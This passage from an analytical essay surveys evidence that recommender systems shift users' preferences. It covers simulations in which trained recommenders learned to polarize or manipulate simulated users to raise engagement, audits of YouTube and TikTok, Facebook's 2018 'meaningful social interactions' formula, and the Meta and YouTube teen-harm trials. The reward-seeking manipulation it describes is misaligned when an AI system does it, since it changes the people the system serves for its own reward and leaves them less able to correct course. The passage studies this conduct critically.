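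Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a news feed, in which showing people an article always raises their interest in its topic, and people who like the top article become more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused extra shift only in those that were right more than 60% of the time, so less accurate ones may be unable to exploit the incentive.

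The researchers wrote the rule that exposure changes interest, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people's interests change. It does show that a new training method can increase the change even when the objective stays the same. To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in the news feed.

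### Software that learns to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for manipulating people's opinions as part of a strategy to maximize long-term engagement. They propose testing for it by comparing the software's recommendations with those it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the recommendations differ, the software is exploiting its influence over users.

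They then simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Each right-wing post this user sees raises their chance of clicking left-wing posts, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies which found that seeing a lot of content from the other side can polarize people.

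The recommender, trained with Q-learning, developed a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked but which pushed them further left. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts. It treated right-wing users the opposite way, and showed the centrist user posts that matched their existing tastes.

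A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. If the strongly left-wing user never changed, 30 left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks. If seeing ten right-wing posts first raised the user's chance of clicking each left-wing post to 75%, the right-wing posts would get one click on average and the remaining 20 left-wing posts would get 15, for a total of 16.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much cruder program, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept settling on the tampering strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. It is also mildly encouraging, since a company that ruled out tampering might not lose much. The result depends heavily on the polarization rule, because the same strategy would lose clicks if seeing posts from the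 other side made these simulated users more moderate.

### Predicting and penalizing a shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect unwanted influence before a company releases a new recommender. They trained a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then used it to predict how users' preferences would develop under the new system. They compared the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with the "natural" preferences users would develop if the recommender chose posts at random.

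These comparisons can also serve as a penalty during training. The recommender then earns reward for showing posts that suit users' initial and natural preferences as well as their current ones. It therefore earns less reward for showing people something they would have disliked before it changed their preferences.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to provide. The table shows how each recommender scored under three sets of preferences. "Engagement" means value according to the preferences users had at the time.

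| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning achieved 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, which optimized only one step ahead, by shifting users toward tastes that made their choices less random. What users ended up watching had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The myopic recommender shifted their tastes in the same direction but less far, so a myopic system can still change people a good deal.

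The penalty kept users much closer to both benchmarks but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight. A company that counts a 0.35% increase in viewing time as a success would probably disagree, although the loss in a real feed could be much smaller or larger. The researchers also designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that this will not happen in every real setting.

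### When a change of taste is legitimate

A man follows a few jazz musicians to better understand his daughter's saxophone playing. The app suggests more, and six months later he loves jazz. Another man watches a few videos about burglaries after a break-in on his street, and his feed gradually fills with crime until he wants to watch little else. Recommendations changed what both men want, but the second case is much more troubling.

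*Risks from causing illegitimate value change* proposes a test that separates them. A change in someone's values is illegitimate if the person cannot direct and correct it, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so. The first man chose to explore jazz and can stop whenever he likes. The second may not have noticed what was happening, and his feed may not change when he objects. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of users' control over TikTok's feed, mentions earlier research in which users complained that pressing "Not Interested" did not stop similar and potentially damaging videos. These complaints do not prove that the button fails, but if it does, users have lost one of their few ways to correct course.

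Manipulation also seems to require that people are at least partly unaware of the attempt to influence them. Carroll and colleagues (2023) argue that people who know about such an attempt are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. This distinction is hard to apply to feeds, because hardly anyone knows in detail how theirs works.

Another approach is to ask people what they think of the change. A company could ask users how much time they want to spend on the app next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their tastes have changed. Later approval proves little by itself, since Bob the conspiracy theorist is happy with what he has become. Initial preferences are not a safe standard either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that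 served only his original ambition would keep him writing poems even though it made him miserable.

Their 2024 paper compares eight objectives for software that can change people's preferences and finds a serious weakness in each. The most cautious objective lets the software influence a person only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as not having the software. This would prevent the software from converting Bob, but in many cases it would also prevent it from doing anything.

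The test based on course correction is easier to use because nobody has to decide which version of a person is right. A company or regulator can check whether people understand what shapes their feed and whether the controls work. The test also does not depend on why the software made a recommendation. A feed can narrow someone's interests illegitimately even if nobody intended it. A music service might steer people toward jazz because jazz fans keep their subscriptions longer, and few customers would have grounds for complaint.

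### What audits of YouTube and TikTok have found

No published study appears to show a deployed recommender steering people's preferences because doing so raised its reward. Researchers would have to show that the recommendations changed what people wanted, that this change raised the reward, and that the recommender would have made different recommendations if it could not have changed people's preferences. The last step requires retraining the company's system, which outsiders cannot do. Most audits have tested the simpler claim that recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme content.

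Even this is hard to answer, because records of what people watched reflect both the algorithm's suggestions and their own choices. Many researchers therefore use sock puppets, which are accounts run by software. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues for first giving these accounts a viewing history, so that YouTube personalizes their recommendations as it would for a real user. If an account then only follows the recommendations, a drift towards extreme videos must come from YouTube.

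But such a drift does not show that YouTube made matters worse, because a real person with the same history might have found more extreme videos on their own. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) added this comparison. It used 125 viewing histories of real Americans from late 2021 and 2022. Of these, 93 came from a group that watched mostly far-right news and made up only about 1% of the histories in the full sample.

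For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar and the third chose a random video from the homepage. On average, all three watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people with centrist tastes and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos.

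In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch there mostly reflects their own preferences.

This is good evidence against a strong and constant pull towards extremes, but weaker evidence about preference shift, because a bot has no tastes to change. The histories also came from people who had been using YouTube, in some cases perhaps for years. If past recommendations had helped to form their tastes, the experiment would count those tastes as their own preferences.

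Averages can also hide harm to a few people. *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* (Paul) reports on researchers who warn that even slight amplification can do damage across an audience as large as YouTube's, which includes about 247 million Americans. In *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) combined 151 audits of YouTube, TikTok and other services and classified 8% to 10% of recommendations as potentially harmful. In the smaller set of audits with suitable data, about a quarter of recommendations actively protected users, and helpful spirals were more likely than harmful ones. These figures count what the systems recommended, and the researchers make no claim about the effect on users.

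Researchers have found fairly strong personalization on TikTok. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real users' data in which 30% to 50% of videos were personalized, with likes and follows having the most influence. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports data from 347 users showing that engagement quickly narrowed the range of videos they saw. A feed will narrow this way even if the recommender is only learning users' existing tastes. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) uses "drift" to mean a gradual change in the mix of videos in a feed, which is all that an audit with simulated users can observe.

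These results may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies three years later and found significant changes. Small differences in how the fake users behaved also affected the results. Data that TikTok supplied under European privacy law indicated that its recommender may have ignored some of the fake users' likes and follows.

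### Experiments on people

Experiments on real people can measure whether recommendations change them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They arranged the recommendations to imitate filter bubbles, where people see only one side, and rabbit holes. More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarize participants' attitudes in the short term.

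However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The theory concerns software that gains by influencing people over many sessions, so a null result after one session is weak evidence against it. The result does count against the idea that a few partisan videos can transform most viewers.

Feelings may shift more easily than opinions. During the 2024 US election campaign, researchers re-ranked people's feeds on X in an experiment. Commenting on it, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that changing how much people see of each side's views often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect, at least in the short term. The experiment shows that a feed can influence how people feel. Because the researchers chose the change, it does not show that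 X's software had learned to do so for reward.

The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to the feedback loop in the simulations. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. People's behaviour changed during the campaign, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and rearranged their feeds, so engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers argue from several patterns in the data, such as which categories gained space in the feed, that persuasion or novelty alone cannot explain the lasting increase.

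The recommender thus turned a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the campaign caused the initial change, and the recommender may only have detected interests that people already had. The study suggests that companies could deliberately use such campaigns to produce lasting changes. It provides no evidence that the recommender promoted certain posts to make people easier to engage.

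The clearest sign of lasting change in users is the habit effect in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that using an app today makes people want it more later. Software rewarded for return visits could exploit this effect without changing anyone's politics or needing a sophisticated model of the human mind. But the experiment did not vary the ranking, so it cannot show whether any feed exploits the effect.

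Companies could find out much more than outsiders. To test whether ranking by engagement changes tastes, they could keep some users on chronological feeds and regularly ask both those users and everyone else what they want to see. They could then compare a recommender that looks one step ahead with one that earns reward for long-term engagement. If the second changed people's tastes more, and in directions that raised its own reward, that would be the first direct evidence for Russell's claim. But companies have little reason to publish such a result, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that outside researchers rarely get permission to look for one.

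## The case for specification failure

Specification failure, the idea that a feed's builders gave it the wrong objective, is the most charitable of the three explanations. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The company gave its recommender system the objective of raising engagement.
2. Someone entitled to set the system's goal wanted something else.
3. In raising engagement, the system sacrificed that other thing.
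4. The person who wanted it did not intend the sacrifice.

Most large feeds rank mainly by engagement, and the theorems about incomplete objectives explain how pursuing engagement could damage whatever such an objective leaves out. Establishing what the people in charge wanted is much harder. Lerman calls the gap between engagement and what people value "functional, not intended", but by "people" she mostly means users, who don't set a feed's objective.

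Testing the argument therefore requires a case where the owner announced what he wanted and records show what staff set the software to optimize. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is the best example.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing the goal he gave his product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in a company post, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), that the system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. His examples included a friend seeking advice and a news article that prompted lots of discussion. He said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts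 that goad people into commenting.

Much of the rest of the account comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In their Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found two motives for the change. Zuckerberg had cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. But comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and the likelihood that people would abandon an app that was bad for them.

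Staff then had just over a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers. Metz describes how they did it in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Staff asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. From this work they built a points system for the first half of 2018, which they called MSI.

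| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event replies, 5 points for some and 30 for others. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words). Staff then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. A like from a close friend earned 1 point, assuming the multiplier for close friends was 1.

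The surveys had already found that many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The points system still gave a reshare with added text the highest score. The experiments with extra feedback also measured what keeps people posting, which can differ from what they find meaningful, since getting into an argument may well lead someone to post more.

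A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had drawn on considerable research and run three tests on users before the launch. She also said that it was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

### What happened to usage and to the posts

On 31 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook, a drop of roughly 5% (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*). Facebook had launched the update less than three weeks earlier, and Mosseri expected it to take months, so the figure covers the beginning at most. The later evidence on time is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, while Metz quotes an internal research note of November 2019 that credits MSI with increasing the time people spent looking at their News Feeds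 during 2018. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but that is a guess.

On other measures, the change did what the business needed. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But in data scientists' repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

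In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories had trouble finding an audience. Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked that November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of many of the 13 other popular publishers and sites in the analysis.

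Political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, according to an April 2019 report by two Facebook researchers. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. But parties have an interest in blaming someone else for their own attacks, and nobody appears to have checked the Polish estimate against the party's posts. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, but the new ranking may not explain the rise, because that period began before the ranking changed and included a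 national crisis.

The evidence on misinformation is better because it includes an experiment. Facebook's researchers found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshared posts. They traced part of the problem to a term in the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In tests, false content spread less when they reduced this term for civic and health posts. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

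The company also reduced the weight of the angry reaction. All reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. By September 2020 staff had cut "angry" to 1.5 points and announced that it would go to zero around 1 October. The same revision removed deleted comments and single-character comments from the count. Staff wrote in the proposal that they had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Reputation was therefore one consideration, although that line does not show how much it mattered.

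### How well the premises hold

Facebook presented the change as a move away from engagement, but the new measure consisted of likes, comments and shares, weighted differently. Haugen's lawyers argued in a complaint to the US securities regulator, reported by Gizmodo, that Zuckerberg had misled investors by saying Facebook would emphasize meaningful interactions over engagement. Whatever the complaint's legal merit, the software was clearly still optimizing for engagement.

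Zuckerberg was entitled to set the goal, and he said publicly that he wanted people to have closer relationships and greater well-being. He has cited the lost hours as proof that he meant it. In an October 2021 statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Zuckerberg Zags*, he asked whether a company "focused on profits over people" would have made such a change. Meta (2023) told the Senate much the same, adding that the change had cost the company billions of dollars in market value.

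This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Facebook gave up viewing time, which it had plenty of, to get comments and original posts, which it was running short of, and executives assured investors that advertising revenue would not suffer. A company that cared only about keeping its users could have made the same trade. Wanting to keep users is compatible with wanting to improve their interactions, and the documents contain signs of both motives. It seems that Zuckerberg wanted both better interactions and more of them, and that the formula could measure only the number of interactions.

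The tests on downstream MSI are good evidence that the formula undermined something he said he wanted, at least for false content. The case that it made politics nastier depends more on self-reports and correlations. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, many of which have grown for decades. That is true, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded people for being divisive.

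Publishers and political parties also contributed to this result. The software ranked posts by predicted reactions, and they learned which posts ranked well and produced more of them. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. An objective that works tolerably well on existing posts can therefore fail on the new posts it encourages people to write.

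Nothing in the documents suggests that anyone at Facebook set out to make people angry in 2018. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said it had hoped to bring people closer together but did not understand how the change might backfire. All four premises therefore hold reasonably well for the launch itself.

### A feed that earns what its owner wants

One objection is that a feed producing the engagement its owner wants is working properly, not misaligned. The owner's interests differ from other people's, and calling the result a design error makes a conflict of interest look like a technical problem.

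*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A system can have one without the other when it imposes externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

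In two of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarization. In one version he finds out and does not change course, which they class as a failure of social alignment. In the other he is dismayed, and they class it as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell which kind of failure occurred by inspecting the code.

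The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Operators who are disappointed with their system's results will welcome better measures and engineering, but those who are content with the results need an outside reason to change the system, such as a law, a tax or pressure from employees and customers.

In Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, Korinek applied the same distinction to Haugen's documents. He judged most of the problems in them to be social failures, because Zuckerberg seemed to have put engagement ahead of the common good. He counted Facebook's promotion of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 as a direct failure, because Zuckerberg wanted the campaign to succeed but misinformation spread on the platform anyway. Korinek described the 2018 change as an attempt to boost meaningful interaction that promoted outrage instead, which also sounds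 like a direct failure.

Most real owners probably resemble a third Mark, who is dismayed by the polarization but keeps the feed because fixing it would cost too much. A useful test for classifying his case is whether the firm, if it understood what its objective was doing, would want to correct the objective for its own reasons and at the actual cost. Asking only whether he regrets the harm isn't enough, because almost any owner, even one who barely cared about the harm, would remove it if doing so were free.

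### Harms that cost Facebook and harms that paid

By this test, the 2018 change produced several different kinds of harm.

| Effect of the change | What it meant for Facebook | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer daily users on Android phones in India (April 2018) | Lost users | Used a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries by the end of September 2018 |
| MSI no longer increased the number of visits (early 2019) | Lost growth | Ranking team concluded that ranking public content was a better strategy |
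| Users felt their feeds had got worse (summer 2018) | Possible loss of trust and users later on | Revised the formula several times |
| False content spread through reshares | More comments and reshares | Reduced the downstream term for civic and health topics in spring 2020 |
| Publishers and parties posted more divisive material | More comments and clicks, but growing criticism | Expanded tests of a lower weight for comments and shares on political posts in August 2021 |

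When Facebook lost users in India because of the formula, staff had a remedy in place within about five months. When the formula spread false and divisive posts, a data scientist proposed limiting long chains of reshares in April 2019, and Facebook took about a year to reduce the downstream term for even a few topics. Part of the difference may be practical, because a loss of daily users shows up quickly in figures that every team watches, while someone has to go looking for misinformation. But one would also expect this difference if the company mainly corrected errors that hurt it.

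Facebook disputes that the harmful posts were profitable. Zuckerberg argued in 2021 that Facebook has a business incentive not to promote angry content, because advertisers do not want their ads beside it, according to Tech Newsday's *Zuckerberg Clarifies Issues On Putting Profit Before Safety*. Advertisers' objections do give the company a reason to limit such content, but in 2020 they did not outweigh Zuckerberg's concern that a wider fix for reshares might reduce engagement.

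The researcher who studied negative comments in November 2018 had a better argument, comparing outrage to fast food, which sells well until people learn what it does to them. If this is right, even the harms that were profitable in 2018 would eventually lose Facebook trust and users, and the company had misjudged its own interests. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people suddenly quit a feed that is no longer worth their time, supports this argument. But the platforms have no agreed way to measure such long-run effects, so a firm can be sincerely unsure whether outrage is profitable over five years, even when this month's gain is obvious.

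Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, ask why companies have not already fixed their recommenders if users would value the result. They consider three possible reasons: better alignment is not worth much money, it is very difficult, or it is a public good that no single company has enough reason to pay for. They favour a combination of the last two. Difficulty explains why Facebook struggled to measure meaning, but not why it made slow progress on reshares, where staff had a fix that worked in tests and the obstacle was that it might reduce engagement.

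Some operators do want the correction. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) studies news recommendations using data from a Danish newspaper, whose publisher employs two of the seven researchers. A recommender trained on clicks can show a different mix of subjects from the one editors intend. The researchers' method compares each subject's share of the recommendations with the share the editors want, then adjusts every article's score accordingly. For example, if crime made up 30% of the recommendations and the editors wanted 15%, the method would halve each crime story's score before rescaling the scores.

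In tests on records of readers' past clicks, moving towards the editors' mix of subjects made the system slightly better at ranking the articles people clicked above those they did not. Giving every subject an equal share generally made it worse. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a live site, and a mix of subjects is much easier to specify than a meaningful conversation. But this is a fairly pure case of specification failure, since the owner has a goal besides clicks and can move towards it with little or no apparent loss of ranking accuracy.

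### When a known error becomes a choice

Another objection accepts that Facebook made an honest mistake in 2018 but denies that it was still a mistake in 2021, because by then the company knew about it, could have fixed it and chose not to. According to a letter from the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee (2021), Haugen testified that Facebook's research showed the change was spreading angry and divisive content, and that the company declined to make adjustments that would have reduced its profits. Fortune (2021) reported that Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy, denied that the company had put engagement ahead of safety.

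The objection is weak for 2018. By November Facebook had poor survey results, a complaint from a publisher and a researcher's warning, but a large company receives many warnings and cannot act on all of them at once. The objection becomes stronger in April 2019. By then staff had heard from parties in several countries, and a colleague had proposed a specific remedy, which an organization that took its stated goal seriously would have tested quickly. This still doesn't show that Zuckerberg, who had the authority to change the goal, had weighed the evidence and decided against changing it.

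By April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on these problems, had briefed Mark Zuckerberg on several proposals. One would have extended the limit on downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) beyond civic and health topics and a few high-risk countries. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he "doesn't think we could go broad", and that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

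Stepanov's memo is a second-hand account of one meeting, and the decision it describes was reasonable in some ways. Facebook had already acted on the topics where false posts seemed most dangerous, and limiting reshares everywhere would also have held back harmless posts. But Zuckerberg's condition put the measure ahead of the goal it was meant to serve. In 2018, MSI was supposed to measure good interactions between people. By 2020, staff had evidence that part of the metric was spreading falsehoods, yet they had to show that a change meant to improve those interactions would not reduce MSI. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, a failure of direct alignment had become a failure of social alignment for the topics he left out.

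Facebook's staff evaluations may have helped keep the measure in place. Haugen said that MSI was tied to employees' bonuses, according to ABC News (2021). Meta told the Senate that its evaluations do not depend on any single metric, and that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased problematic content along with engagement. Under that standard, Meta would have had to count the 2018 formula as a failure.

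In August 2021, about sixteen months after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. User surveys and criticism of Facebook's role before the attack on the US Capitol that January had prompted the company to show less politics. Facebook now wanted a correction whose drawbacks it had been unwilling to accept in 2020, and by then leaving the formula alone was doing much of its harm to Facebook itself.

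## The case for corporate misuse

"Specification failure" is a poor name for a harm that a company has noticed and accepted, as Facebook accepted some of the falsehoods its 2018 formula spread. The alternative is corporate misuse, in which a firm knowingly uses its own system in ways that wrong the people it affects. In March 2026, in cases concerning children, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube on a claim of roughly this kind, and a New Mexico jury found against Meta.

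### When the developer is the accused

In discussions of AI risk, "misuse" usually means that someone sets out to do harm with someone else's system, as when a fraudster gets a chatbot to write scam emails. The developer is supposed to stop them by refusing requests and closing accounts. This doesn't work when the developer is the one accused of misuse, because it would have to police itself. Courts and regulators have to police the company instead, often years later and with documents it wanted to keep private.

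Corporate misuse is also harder to prove. A request for scam emails leaves little doubt about what the fraudster wants, but companies rarely want to hurt their users, and one team may know about a harm while another makes the decisions. Almost no company would be guilty of misuse if it required a wish to injure people, while almost every large company would be if it required only that an employee had foreseen an injury.

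American criminal law commonly distinguishes four states of mind, which help define misuse more precisely. The table applies them to a hypothetical company whose midnight notifications cause some teenagers to lose sleep.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company wants the harm, as an end or as a means | It wants teenagers to sleep less so that they scroll more |
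| Knowledge | It does not want the harm but is practically certain of it | It has data showing that the notifications keep many of them awake |
| Recklessness | It is aware of a serious risk and ignores it | Staff warn that the notifications probably keep them awake, and nobody checks |
| Negligence | It is unaware of a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed | Nobody has thought about what midnight notifications do |

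Purpose and knowledge both count as knowing use. Recklessness is a borderline case, since a company that declines to check may lack knowledge only because it preferred not to know. Negligence can be a serious failing, but it is not knowing use, because the company never considered that it might be wronging people in that way.

A company can also intend one result, foresee another and overlook a third. Its staff may send the notifications to lengthen sessions, know that teenagers lose sleep, and never consider that a few may become depressed. An internal target for time spent therefore proves only that the company intended people to spend more time. But if compulsive use is itself a harm, a company that tries to make people unable to stop is trying to cause harm.

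### What the internal evidence supports

To make out the charge, an accuser has to establish four things:

1. The company controlled what its system optimized and how its features worked.
2. It knew that these were harming users.
3. It kept or strengthened them because it gained from them.
4. It thereby wronged those users, which is more than harming them.

Control is the easiest part of the case to establish. Staff choose the weights in a ranking score and decide whether the next video plays automatically. In Los Angeles, jurors saw documents about YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of raising viewing to more than a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Google's lawyer, Luis Li, replied that users ultimately control how they use their devices. Users do control their devices, but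 putting down a phone does not change the company's goal.

Zuckerberg testified that Meta doesn't design its platforms to maximize time spent and focuses on giving users value. He disputed internal documents that suggested otherwise. Two jurors later told reporters that he had appeared to change parts of his testimony.

Most of the written evidence of knowledge comes from the New Mexico case. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) describes several internal Meta documents that the judge relied on.

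| Date | Document | What staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Internal test | 26% of the people whom Meta recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
| May 2020 | Presentation | Approval is a huge reward for teenagers, and fewer notifications mean fewer sessions and less time spent |
| October 2020 | Internal chat | "People You May Know", which suggests accounts, was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors |
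| August 2022 | Presentation, "Late Night Use" | 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviours associated with problematic use |

The findings on groomers, adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, are the most damaging. Introducing a child to a predator is clearly harmful, while scientists may disagree about whether scrolling causes depression. Recommender systems also made the introductions. But these systems suggested accounts, so the findings reveal little about how posts are ranked. The findings also show only what some staff knew, and the people in charge may not have known the same things.

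The May 2020 presentation is good evidence that staff understood how notifications keep teenagers coming back, but not that they expected anyone to fall ill. The 18.3% figure is closer to evidence of harm, but "behaviours associated with problematic use" is a much looser category than a diagnosis, and the figure alone cannot show how many of these teenagers would have had similar problems without Instagram. Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs". If he was right, at least some staff thought the features were against users' interests.

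As evidence of what Meta hoped to gain, the Los Angeles jury saw a company document that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes another memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return regularly to Instagram as to rival apps, even though Instagram's minimum age is 13.

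Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, described how Instagram strengthened such a design. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, he said that Instagram once showed people a message saying they were all caught up, but later added suggested posts at the bottom of the feed so that they could keep scrolling. He also said that internal reviews weakened safety features until they no longer worked. By his count, fewer than 20 members of the well-being team worked on the main teenage problems, such as suicide, at a company with about 30,000 engineers. That comparison probably overstates the neglect, since other teams may have done related work, but Béjar saw first-hand how such projects fared.

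Zuckerberg responded in court by asking why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. One reason, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, is the conflict between people's impulsive and deliberating selves. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most participants who received a tool for limiting their use chose to use it. The plaintiff in Los Angeles similarly testified that cyberbullying made her feel bad but staying away from social media made her feel worse.

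The fourth premise needs an argument as well as evidence. A climbing gym knows that some members will break an ankle, but it does not wrong them if they are adults, it has explained the risk and its mats are sound. Children who use Instagram are too young to consent to much, and a nine-year-old is unlikely to work out on her own that an app may be bad for her. If the company knows about the danger and does not tell her or her parents, she has a complaint that the injured climber lacks. The warnings therefore mattered a good deal in the Los Angeles trial.

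### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian who appears in court papers as K.G.M., testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps made her check them compulsively and worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. At school she would run to the bathroom to see how many likes her posts had. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Her case was the first of several test cases, with thousands of similar lawsuits pending.

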